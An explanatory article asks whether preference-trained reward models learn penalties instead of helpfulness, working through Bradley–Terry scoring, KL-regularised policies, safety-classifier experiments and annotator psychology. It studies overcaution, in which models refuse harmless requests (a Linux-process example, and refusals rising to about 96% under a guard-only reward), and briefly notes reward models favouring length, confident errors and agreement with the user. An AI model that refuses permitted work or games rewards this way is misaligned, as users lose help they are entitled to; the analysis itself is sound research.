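# Do preference-trained reward models learn penalties rather than helpfulness?

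## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what the claim says

A language model that has learned only from internet text will continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in a later stage called post-training, which requires a measure of how good an answer is. A program can check the result of a math problem but not the quality of a condolence letter, so for tasks like the letter, developers collect comparisons in which a person or another language model (an AI judge) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives any answer a single score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

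A recurring complaint about RLHF is that the comparisons mostly teach the reward model to spot faults. Judges easily mark down a false date or a rude remark, but find it harder to agree on which of two sound answers is better. On this view, a language model trained against such a reward model refuses harmless requests and writes correct but dull prose.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and much later work builds on that method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers to write sample answers to prompts, then trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For a set of 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine answers at a time, most of them from the imitation-trained model. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers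 to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give thirty-six.

To make the reward model, OpenAI took the imitation-trained network, removed the final layer, which produces next-word predictions, and trained the rest to output one number. In the last step, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy toward higher scores. The objective also included a term that penalized the policy for moving away from the reference model, the version it had started from.

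Each label in such a dataset records only which answer the labeller preferred, not why. Labellers also often disagree, and InstructGPT's agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The meaning of "better" depends on what labellers are asked. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic using two separate sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the other answer became the preferred one for training.

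Training methods have since changed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to fit the policy directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change in an answer's probability relative to the reference model serves as the reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes newer methods that rely heavily on tasks a program can check. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for example, was trained with preference-trained reward models only in the final stage, alongside checkable problems. A reward model may therefore account for only part of what a current language model has learned, which makes it harder to attribute any particular habit to the reward model.

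### What a score means

The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For one prompt, let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Training looks for the network weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

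loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is about 82%. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller picks A and 1.70 if the labeller picks B. The loss always pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal strength. If the label is A, it pushes r(A) up and r(B) down with a strength of 0.18. If the label is B, the directions reverse and the strength rises to 0.82, because the model gave B only about an 18% chance of being picked.

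The formula therefore has no separate terms for praise and blame. Training raises A's score relative to B's in the same way whether A was preferred because its explanation was unusually clear or because B contained an invented quotation. The network may learn to detect invented quotations, clear explanations, or something that merely goes along with either, depending on the regularities across thousands of pairs.

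Subtracting 10 from both scores puts A at −8.0 and B at −9.5. The gap is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any amount, and the amount can differ between prompts, because the formula only compares answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

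The trained policy does not change either, as Rafailov and colleagues showed. The policy that best trades reward against drift has the form

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is an answer, π₀ is the reference model, β sets how strongly training discourages drift from π₀, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. With β = 1 and a reference model that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A about 4.5 times as often as B, whether the scores are 2.0 and 0.5 or −8.0 and −9.5.

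The zero point of a reward model's scores is a convention, so "mostly penalties" cannot mean "mostly negative scores". OpenAI set InstructGPT's zero point so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, and a negative score meant only "below that average". *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave two correct answers very different negative scores: −1.3 for Novak Djokovic and −19.3 for Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. Another reward model, ArmoRM, gave every name tested a small positive score, right or wrong.

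Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. Suppose an excellent answer scores 1.1, an acceptable one 1.0 and a faulty one −3.0. The acceptable answer then beats the faulty one with a probability of 98%, while the excellent answer beats the acceptable one with a probability of only 52%. If the excellent and acceptable answers had the same score, the reward would be penalty-only, meaning that it would lower the score of faulty answers but not distinguish among the rest. Whether a reward is penalty-only therefore doesn't depend on where zero is set.

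A single feature of the text can also be called a penalty if the answer is compared with the same answer without that feature. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports such experiments on a reward model with about seven billion parameters. Switching off an internal feature that responds to the phrase "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02, so the feature had worked as a penalty. Other features worked as bonuses, including one for "No problem!" after a thank-you. The model was small and weak by current standards, but it had clearly learned bonuses as well as penalties, though not always for good reasons.

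### Three meanings of the claim

A violation is an identifiable fault in an answer, such as harmful content, a false statement or a failure to follow an instruction. For example, an essay contains a violation if it cites a journal article that does not exist. The annotation guideline in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) lists fabricated references among the critical errors that typically outweigh an answer's good qualities.

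Over-refusal means declining a harmless request that deserves an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reproduces a well-known example in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the assistant declines to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

Blandness is harder to define. It covers answers that are acceptable but generic or noncommittal, and answers that barely vary between attempts or models. For single answers, *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of creative writing by ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, offers a usable scale from 0 to 3. A 3 is creative, a 2 is well built but predictable, and a 1 is technically correct but follows a rigid template. If a prompt asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home, a bland answer recounts those events in order and adds nothing memorable.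 Sameness across answers needs a different measure, because a rater who sees only one story can't tell whether others are like it.

With these terms the complaint about RLHF splits into claims about the data, the reward model and the policy.

The claim about the data is that the two answers in a preference pair differ mainly in their faults, so the loser usually lost because of a violation. To test this, researchers can read pairs or ask annotators for their reasons, then count how often neither answer contained a violation and one won on merit. The count depends on both the judges and the source of the answers, because a weak model makes so many mistakes that almost any pair drawn from it will contain one.

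The reward claim is that the reward model separates bad answers from acceptable ones better than it separates acceptable answers from excellent ones. Testing this requires pairs sorted by quality and a measure of how often people agree on the same pairs. If people split evenly over two good answers, a reward model that does the same has not made an error. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why accuracy matters at the upper end of the scale. The formula for the trained policy depends exponentially on the score, so the top answers gain the most probability and errors among them do the most damage. They calculate that if the true quality of the reference model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward model that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly brings the policy close to the best achievable result at moderate drift.

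The policy claim is that the trained model refuses more or becomes bland because its reward model learned penalties rather than helpfulness. Counting refusals in a finished model cannot establish that cause. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing policies that differ only in the reward used to train them.

### Who asserts it, and where the chain can break

In an early statement of the claim, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the company's previous assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. It attributes this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs, an explanation that doesn't extend to comparisons in general. *Beyond Correctness* goes further and concludes that current RLHF methods mainly learn to detect objective errors. Cheng (2026), in *Via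 Negativa for AI Alignment*, shares some of the diagnosis but argues that learning what to avoid is enough for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

Lambert argues that the training method is usually wrongly blamed for over-refusals like the Linux one. In his view, the developers' guidelines for the data determine the balance between caution and usefulness, and system prompts (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and separate safety filters also play a part. He adds that such refusals have become less prominent. If the guidelines are responsible, the algorithm is not at fault, but the claim about the data could still be true. The remedy he describes in an earlier essay, *How RLHF works, part 2*, also depends on the data. The refusal is the chosen answer in the pair when the model should not fulfil a request, but developers can make it the rejected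 answer when the request is borderline but harmless.

Experiments on small networks by Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, support this. They used the same loss to train separate reward models on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on both. In one example, the model trained on harmlessness data scored a refusal above an informative answer, while the other two ranked them the other way round. This suggests that the loss function alone does not make reward models score refusals higher.

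The data claim could be true and the reward claim still false, because a reward model trained on fault-ridden pairs may learn to score something other than faults. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in three settings that the gains in reward during RLHF came largely from longer answers. Favoring length is a positive preference, though a superficial one, and a policy trained to satisfy it is more likely to ramble than to refuse.

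Over-refusal can also arise in training that uses no reward model. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied supervised safety training, in which a model learns to imitate correct responses, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones that sound risky. They compared how individual examples change the network's weights. The changes from harmful prompts aligned more closely with those for refusing the risky-sounding prompts than with those for answering them. Learning to refuse dangerous requests can therefore also make a model more likely to refuse harmless ones, even when every label is correct. The network they analyzed, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had already been through RLHF, so reward models may still have contributed to the problem. But a refusal to explain how to kill a Linux process is, on its own, weak evidence about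 what any reward model has learned.

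## What a reward that only marks mistakes does to a model

Even if critics of RLHF are right that the reward model lowers the score of every violation and scores all other answers alike, the trained model will not necessarily refuse more or write worse. In an idealised case that can be worked out mathematically, a penalty-only reward that makes no errors leaves the policy roughly as forthcoming and as dull as the reference model. Refusals increase when the reward also penalises good answers by mistake, and a modest error rate can be enough to cause this.

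### The best policy under a penalty-only reward

RLHF usually seeks the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers y to a given prompt. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give each answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy more often produces answers that the reference model rarely gives.

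The best policy is the one in Rafailov and colleagues' formula, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the standard short proof, which rewrites the objective as

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

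π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If the reward is 0 for a faultless answer and −4 for a violation, the exponential equals 1 when A and B are both faultless, so their odds don't change. If the reference model writes a flat explanation three times as often as a vivid one, the trained model will too. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Their target distribution gives every text with a curse a probability of zero and multiplies the original probabilities of all other texts by the same factor.

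A refusal counts as faultless, so it gains only its proportional share of the probability that violations lose. If a tenth of the reference model's answers contain violations and training removes them all, a refusal rate of 10% rises to 11%. The gain is large only where the model usually goes wrong. If the reference model refuses a hard question 10% of the time, answers it correctly 9% of the time and answers it wrongly the other 81%, perfect detection of the errors would raise the refusal rate to 53%. Few people would call that over-refusal, since training removed only wrong answers.

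Under the formula, training can lead to frequent refusals of ordinary harmless requests in two ways. The reward model may reward refusals themselves, as it would if crowdworkers preferred evasive replies. With β at 0.5, a one-point bonus for refusing raises a 10% refusal rate to 45%. Or the reward model may penalize good answers that it misclassifies as violations.

All this depends on the KL term. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Under a penalty-only reward, every faultless answer gets the same top score, so a policy that always refuses scores as well as one that always helps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model toward a narrow set of outcomes. The KL term opposes that pressure but doesn't remove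 it, and developers have to tune its strength.

### How false alarms become refusals

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless request 10% of the time, answers cautiously 50% of the time and answers in detail 40% of the time. None of these answers contains a violation. The reward model never flags a refusal, but it wrongly flags 10% of cautious answers and 30% of detailed ones, perhaps because longer, more specific text contains more that could be mistaken for a violation. If each flag subtracts 4 points, the average reward is 0 for refusals, −0.4 for cautious answers and −1.2 for detailed ones.

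With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the three starting shares by 1, e^(−0.8) and e^(−2.4), giving 0.100, 0.225 and 0.036, which sum to 0.361. Refusals make up 0.100/0.361, or about 28%, of the trained policy's answers. With β at 0.1, which lets the policy move much further from its starting point, they make up about 92%.

| Reward | Refusal | Cautious answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
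| None (reference model) | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| False alarms only, β = 0.5 | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| False alarms only, β = 0.1 | 92% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| False alarms plus helpfulness, β = 0.5 | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| False alarms plus helpfulness, β = 0.1 | 1% | 14% | 85% |

The model's answers lose detail before it starts refusing most requests. At β = 0.5 it still answers most of them, but cautious answers outnumber detailed ones by six to one, so a user would notice blandness before refusals.

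The last two rows add a helpfulness reward of 0 for refusing, 0.5 for a cautious answer and 1.5 for a detailed one. The reward model still makes the same mistakes, but the totals are now 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which reverses the earlier order and puts the detailed answer first. Weakening the anchor to the reference model then helps the user, because it makes detailed answers more likely. A reward model can therefore be quite oversensitive to faults without causing refusals, provided it also rewards helpful content enough.

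The calculation assumes that every detailed answer gets the same average penalty of 1.2 points. This fits a reward model that marks down the whole style slightly because it cannot distinguish the faulty detailed answers from the rest. Suppose instead that the same three detailed answers in ten lose 4 points every time and the other seven never lose any. The policy can then drop the three and keep the seven. Refusals rise to only 12%, detailed answers keep a 34% share, and lowering β further changes almost nothing. Spreading the penalty across all detailed answers therefore does far more damage than concentrating the same total on some of them.

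### Training against a safety classifier

Alibaba's Qwen team ran an experiment close to this idealised case. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The team used it as the reward to further train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In the "guard-only" version, an answer earned 1 point if the classifier labelled it safe and 0 otherwise, regardless of how helpful it was.

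Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% when the model answered without reasoning first, and from 6.5% to 95.2% when it reasoned. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a 96.6% refusal rate means the model refused about 135 harmless prompts even if it refused every harmful one. Scores on mathematics and coding tests hardly changed, so the model had kept its abilities.

A perfect fault detector could not have produced this result under the formula. By the stricter of two independent judges, 47.5% of the original model's answers were safe. At most 12.9% of all answers were refusals, so at least 34.6% were safe and not refusals. Removing violations can only increase their share, so refusals should have stayed below about 65%.

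The Qwen team did not isolate what caused the rest. One possible cause is false alarms, because the reward treated "controversial" answers as unsafe. Another is a weak anchor to the reference model. A third is that a network uses the same weights for all prompts, and every prompt in this training run came from a harmful or adversarial set. The formula does not account for this because it treats each prompt separately.

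Chen and colleagues traced such spillover in supervised safety training, which uses no reward model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that after safety training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of attacks but also rejected over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. A smaller model tended to refuse even benign prompts early in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock refusal phrase in safety examples from the explanation that follows it, and finds that the phrase contributes substantially to false refusals.

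The Qwen team also tried a hybrid reward, in which a second model scored helpfulness and scores were capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. The refusal rate without the reasoning stage fell to 5.3%, below the starting rate. The model's win rate on a benchmark of open-ended requests rose to 10.7%, after guard-only training had lowered it from 9.5% to 8.5%. But the stricter judge rated only 86.5% of answers safe, compared with 99.7% under the guard-only reward. Because the hybrid reward both encouraged helpfulness and penalized refusals, it is unclear which had the larger effect.

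Adding a second score may not always be enough. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer, even with finely graded scores, does not teach one model to meet both aims. Its remedy is to train the model to reason through risky interpretations of a request before it answers.

### Cheng's case for prohibitions

Cheng gives a structural explanation for the power of negative feedback. An annotator choosing the better of two answers weighs accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right choice for each depends on the others. For example, how much detail is useful depends on what the reader already knows, which also affects what counts as concise. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can fully specify such a standard, and that models therefore learn surface features such as agreement with the user.

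An annotator who is asked what is wrong with an answer can point to separate items that anyone can check, such as a false statement about a capital city or a piece of working malware. In Cheng's account, prohibitions are discrete because each one either applies or does not, independent because none relies on the others, and valid in every context. They also converge, because each new prohibition rules out some answers and never readmits any, so after enough of them the remaining answers are approximately acceptable. Cheng bases this account on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general law but no number of confirmations can prove it. Cheng relies on published experiments rather than new ones.

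Refusals are the obvious difficulty. "I can't help with that" states no falsehood, contains no malware and contradicts nothing, so it passes however many prohibitions of this kind are added. So does an answer that says almost nothing. A developer can forbid needless refusals, as the Qwen team did with its cap of −5. But whether a refusal is needless depends on who is asking and what they want, and Cheng attributes this kind of dependence on context to preferences. Almost any merit can be reworded as a prohibition ("do not leave out the example that would make this clear"), but the negative wording does not make the underlying standard discrete.

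Safety rules also vary more than the argument implies. Qwen3Guard has a strict setting that counts controversial prompts as unsafe and a loose setting that counts them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the two on public datasets using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms (100 is perfect). In the four-billion-parameter version, the strict setting scored 90.9 on the Aegis dataset and 67.9 on one from OpenAI, while the loose setting scored 75.3 and 80.2. The two sets of labels evidently use different thresholds for harm. The disagreement was smaller for answers than for prompts. Cheng's description fits plain factual errors much better than harm.

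Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone "may resist negative specification", and proposes to keep learning them from preferences, alongside the prohibitions. This proposal is closer to the combined reward in the last rows of the table than to a penalty-only reward. Over-refusal and blandness are failures of the qualities that Cheng would still learn from preferences.

### Learning only from wrong solutions

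The most striking result Cheng cites is from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two Qwen models on 7,500 math problems, with eight attempted solutions to each. A program gave correct solutions +1 and wrong ones −1. The researchers trained one group of models only to make the correct solutions more likely, and another only to make the wrong ones less likely. They call the second method negative sample reinforcement.

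Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of the test problems in the MATH dataset at the first attempt. Negative-only training, which penalizes wrong solutions but gives no credit for correct ones, raised this to 75.7%. That is close to the 76.6% from PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from both. Zhu and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of a wrong step raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely, and in a well-prepared model many of these are right.

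In tests by Zhu and colleagues, penalising errors preserved variety in a model's answers while reinforcing successes reduced it, which bears directly on the complaint about blandness. The researchers counted how many problems a model solved at least once in 256 attempts, a measure that favours models that try different approaches. The untrained and negative-only models both solved 96.9%, while the positive-only model solved 91.2%. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the untrained model solved 46.7%, the negative-only model 53.3% and the positive-only model 43.3%.

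The two methods have the same goal. The probabilities of a correct and an incorrect solution add up to 1, so making incorrect solutions rarer makes correct ones more common. Both methods also use a penalty-only reward in the sense defined earlier, because the checking program does not rank one correct solution above another.

The difference comes from learning from limited samples. Suppose the model's next step could be a wrong one, with probability 0.6, or one of two right ones, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. When the model samples the wrong step, negative-only training lowers that step's probability and raises those of both right steps. When the model samples the more common right step, positive-only training raises that step's probability and lowers all the others, including that of the other right step. Averaged over infinitely many samples, the two methods would make identical changes,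 but in a real run, positive-only training keeps strengthening whichever correct solutions turned up first.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) narrowed the finding in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which repeated the comparison on three models. Negative-only training again kept outputs varied, but it matched the full method on repeated attempts only with Qwen2.5-7B-Math. It damaged the reasoning of a model that had already learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions, and it eventually made Qwen3-8B-Base produce garbled characters. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance decline after hundreds of training steps, and they got their best overall results by giving correct solutions a tenth of their usual weight.

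Tang and colleagues also found that negative-only training made answers longer and positive-only training made them shorter. This seems to conflict with Cheng's prediction that models become more concise as they learn more about what to avoid. But the prediction is about more capable models in general, and mathematical solutions may be a special case.

### From checkable mathematics to open-ended answers

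An important difference between mathematics and conversation is that a math solution without a correct final answer earns −1, so a refusal counts as a mistake. The model therefore has to do the task to avoid the penalty, which isn't true with a safety classifier. The checking program also rarely marks a correct answer wrong, since it compares the final answer with a known one.

Negative feedback also relies on the model already being able to produce good alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 attempts. But if nearly all of a reference model's short stories are competent and predictable, removing the incompetent ones leaves the predictable ones. Zhu and colleagues leave open how their method would work on subjective tasks. They add that a reward model's scores have no fixed sign during training, because the algorithm often subtracts the batch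 average. The same answer can therefore count as a success or a failure depending on how good the other answers in the batch are.

In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried negative-only training on open-ended requests. They took 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a reward model rank four answers to each from Gemma 2B, a small language model. The top two served as positive examples and the bottom two as negative ones. The model improved from the negative examples alone, but only with a strong KL term, and more slowly than when it used both. A "negative" answer was one ranked in the lower half, and it might have been sound but less good than the others, so these labels carried information about quality that a list of violations would lack.

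*RLNVR* (2025) describes a worse result from penalising specific faults. It trained a text generator with separate deductions for repetition, lack of variety, empty responses and echoing the prompt. Together, the deductions outweighed the positive rewards, and the model began copying simple text, including its own prompt, even though echoing the prompt was penalised. The developers fixed this by cutting the penalties by 60–75%. This is a report from a development process, not a controlled comparison, but the behaviour is what a policy would learn if every attempt at something original risked several penalties.

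Cheng also cites two methods for training ordinary assistants, KTO and D2O, and neither relies on negative feedback alone. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces preference pairs with single answers marked desirable or undesirable. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as more sensitive to losses than to equal gains. Cheng reads KTO as confirming that bad examples deserve more weight. But its default setting weights the two kinds equally, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when desirable examples carried between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. They think this is because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and they expect the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxicity.

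KTO kept its lead over direct preference optimization after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. But they multiplied the weight of the rest by about 13, so desirable examples still counted for a third more in total than undesirable ones. In a separate test, halving the weight of desirable examples cut the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling it lowered the score to 45.3.

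Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) introduced distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) in *Negating Negatives*. Many of the preferred answers in their safety data were themselves harmful, so they kept only the rejected ones. Simply making the rejected answers less likely did not work. On a scale where lower is safer, Alpaca-7B's score fell only from 1.36 to 1.21, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original in just 20% of comparisons.

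D2O instead contrasts each rejected answer with 11 answers that the model writes itself, some of them under instructions to behave morally. These answers are effectively positive examples, and much of the drop in harmfulness depends on the instructions. Harmfulness fell to −4.27 with them but only to 1.09 without them. Direct preference optimization on the full dataset, which had 23 times as many human labels, reduced it to −3.16. However, D2O's helpfulness score dropped from −11.86 to −13.17.

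Duan and colleagues then gave the method better positive examples, which GPT-4o had screened for quality, and trained a different model, Phi-3-mini. Harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

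## How annotators notice and weigh faults and merits

The complaint that RLHF teaches fault-finding assumes that annotators notice faults more easily than merits, give them more weight and agree about them more often. Psychologists have studied the weighting for decades, but mostly in judgments of other people, so applying their results to chatbot answers is an extrapolation. Researchers who studied people rating AI answers found that raters do mark answers down for faults, but that they also miss many factual errors and reward length and a confident tone.

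### Bad traits and good traits

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research from across psychology and concluded that bad events and bad information affect people more than good ones of the same size. Losing $50, for example, upsets people more than gaining $50 pleases them. The evidence closest to annotation concerns first impressions. In a 1965 experiment, participants read lists of traits describing a stranger. The good and bad traits were chosen to be equally far from neutral, but the bad ones changed participants' overall impression more. In a 1961 study of job interviewers, it took 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to turn a decision to hire into a rejection and 8.8 favourable ones to reverse a rejection.

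Baumeister and colleagues point out that interviewers have reason to be wary, because a bad hire may do more harm than missing a good one. An annotator choosing between two answers has no such reason unless the guidelines create one.

The review also describes an exception, found by Skowronski and Carlston. Dishonest acts shaped people's expectations of a person more than honest acts did, but intelligent acts counted for more than stupid ones. Their explanation is that dishonest people also tell the truth much of the time, so a lie is more revealing than a true statement. Anyone can do something stupid, but only a capable person can do something brilliant, so a brilliant act reveals more about ability. If annotators judged AI answers in the same way, they would judge harmlessness by the worst thing in an answer and helpfulness by the best. However, a later experiment found that bad information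 dominated people's overall impressions even when it concerned ability.

The analogy also may not hold because Skowronski and Carlston's participants were predicting how a person would behave, whereas an annotator grades a single text. A false date makes an answer worse whether or not other dates are likely to be wrong too.

However, *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, cites experiments in which people training reinforcement learning agents gave much more praise than criticism. This habit can't show up in preference pairs, because each has exactly one winner and one loser.

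### Choosing the better answer or rejecting the worse

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed that people weigh merits more when they choose an option and faults more when they reject one. He tested this with eight problems, each pairing an option that had striking good and bad features with one that had fewer of either. If this holds for AI answers, annotators comparing a vivid explanation that has one mistake with a plain, correct one should favour the vivid one more often when asked to pick the better answer than when asked to reject the worse one.

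If so, the usual annotation method would work against the complaint about RLHF, since most annotators are asked to pick the better answer. The main exception is Anthropic's early harmlessness data, where crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer.

However, the effect has been hard to reproduce. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three follow-ups and classes two as failures and one as mixed. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, a large project to repeat published experiments, found a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people and reproduced the original result in only two.

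Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later*, replied that several features had changed from attractive to unattractive, or the reverse, since 1993. When they updated the features, the original effect returned. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* favours another account, in which people magnify the gap they already see between the options to different degrees when choosing and when rejecting. All of these experiments used everyday decisions rather than AI answers, and they give little reason to expect preference data to lean consistently toward faults or merits.

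### Errors that annotators miss

People can only weigh the faults they notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on 900 texts, mainly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

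Refusing a reasonable request lowered annotators' ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt had said lowered them much less. Harmful content and bad grammar had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the experiment was unlikely to detect any effect. The experiment also could not have shown that faults outweigh merits, because all ten criteria were faults. Hosking and colleagues left out qualities they considered too subjective, such as how easy a text is to understand.

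In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They also checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for authoritative answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers also received the lowest quality scores.

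These raters therefore missed some real faults and penalised answers for faults they didn't have. Across all the answers, perceived confidence correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply sound more confident. A reward model trained on such scores would be more likely to encourage confident mistakes than the noncommittal answers that critics of RLHF describe.

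As an attention check, the experiment also included pairs in which one text had been written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a general impression first, which then affects how they judge the details. If so, one glaring fault makes annotators think they see others, and when researchers ask why an answer lost, annotators will probably list some faults they perceived only because they had already judged the answer to be worse.

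### Length, detail and other things people reward

A study that measured merits as well as faults would be more informative, and the public dataset PRISM allows something close to that. For PRISM, participants from many countries talked with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers, scored by 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

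Length had the strongest association with the score. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, while similar increases in relevance to the message and in the use of lists and headings were associated with gains of 3.7 and 1.9 points. The researchers also counted visible defects: text that broke off, repeated phrases and made-up continuations of the dialogue. Answers with fewer of these defects scored 1.6 points higher. Answers with refusal wording scored 2.1 points lower, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that at least one AI judge was somewhat more tolerant of refusals than people are. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to the score.

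The visible defects thus mattered less than length, but the researchers did not measure false statements. They estimated how informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalised words, which does not measure accuracy. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, but the data can't show whether they were right.

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily baseless either. In their written comments, 32% of participants praised detail at least once and 12% praised brevity. Another 24% asked for longer answers at some point, while 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers' search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight in their scores, so the comments reflected how they judged. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal,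 Dang and Grover, 2023), by contrast, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. The effect of length evidently depends on the task and on how much the answers vary.

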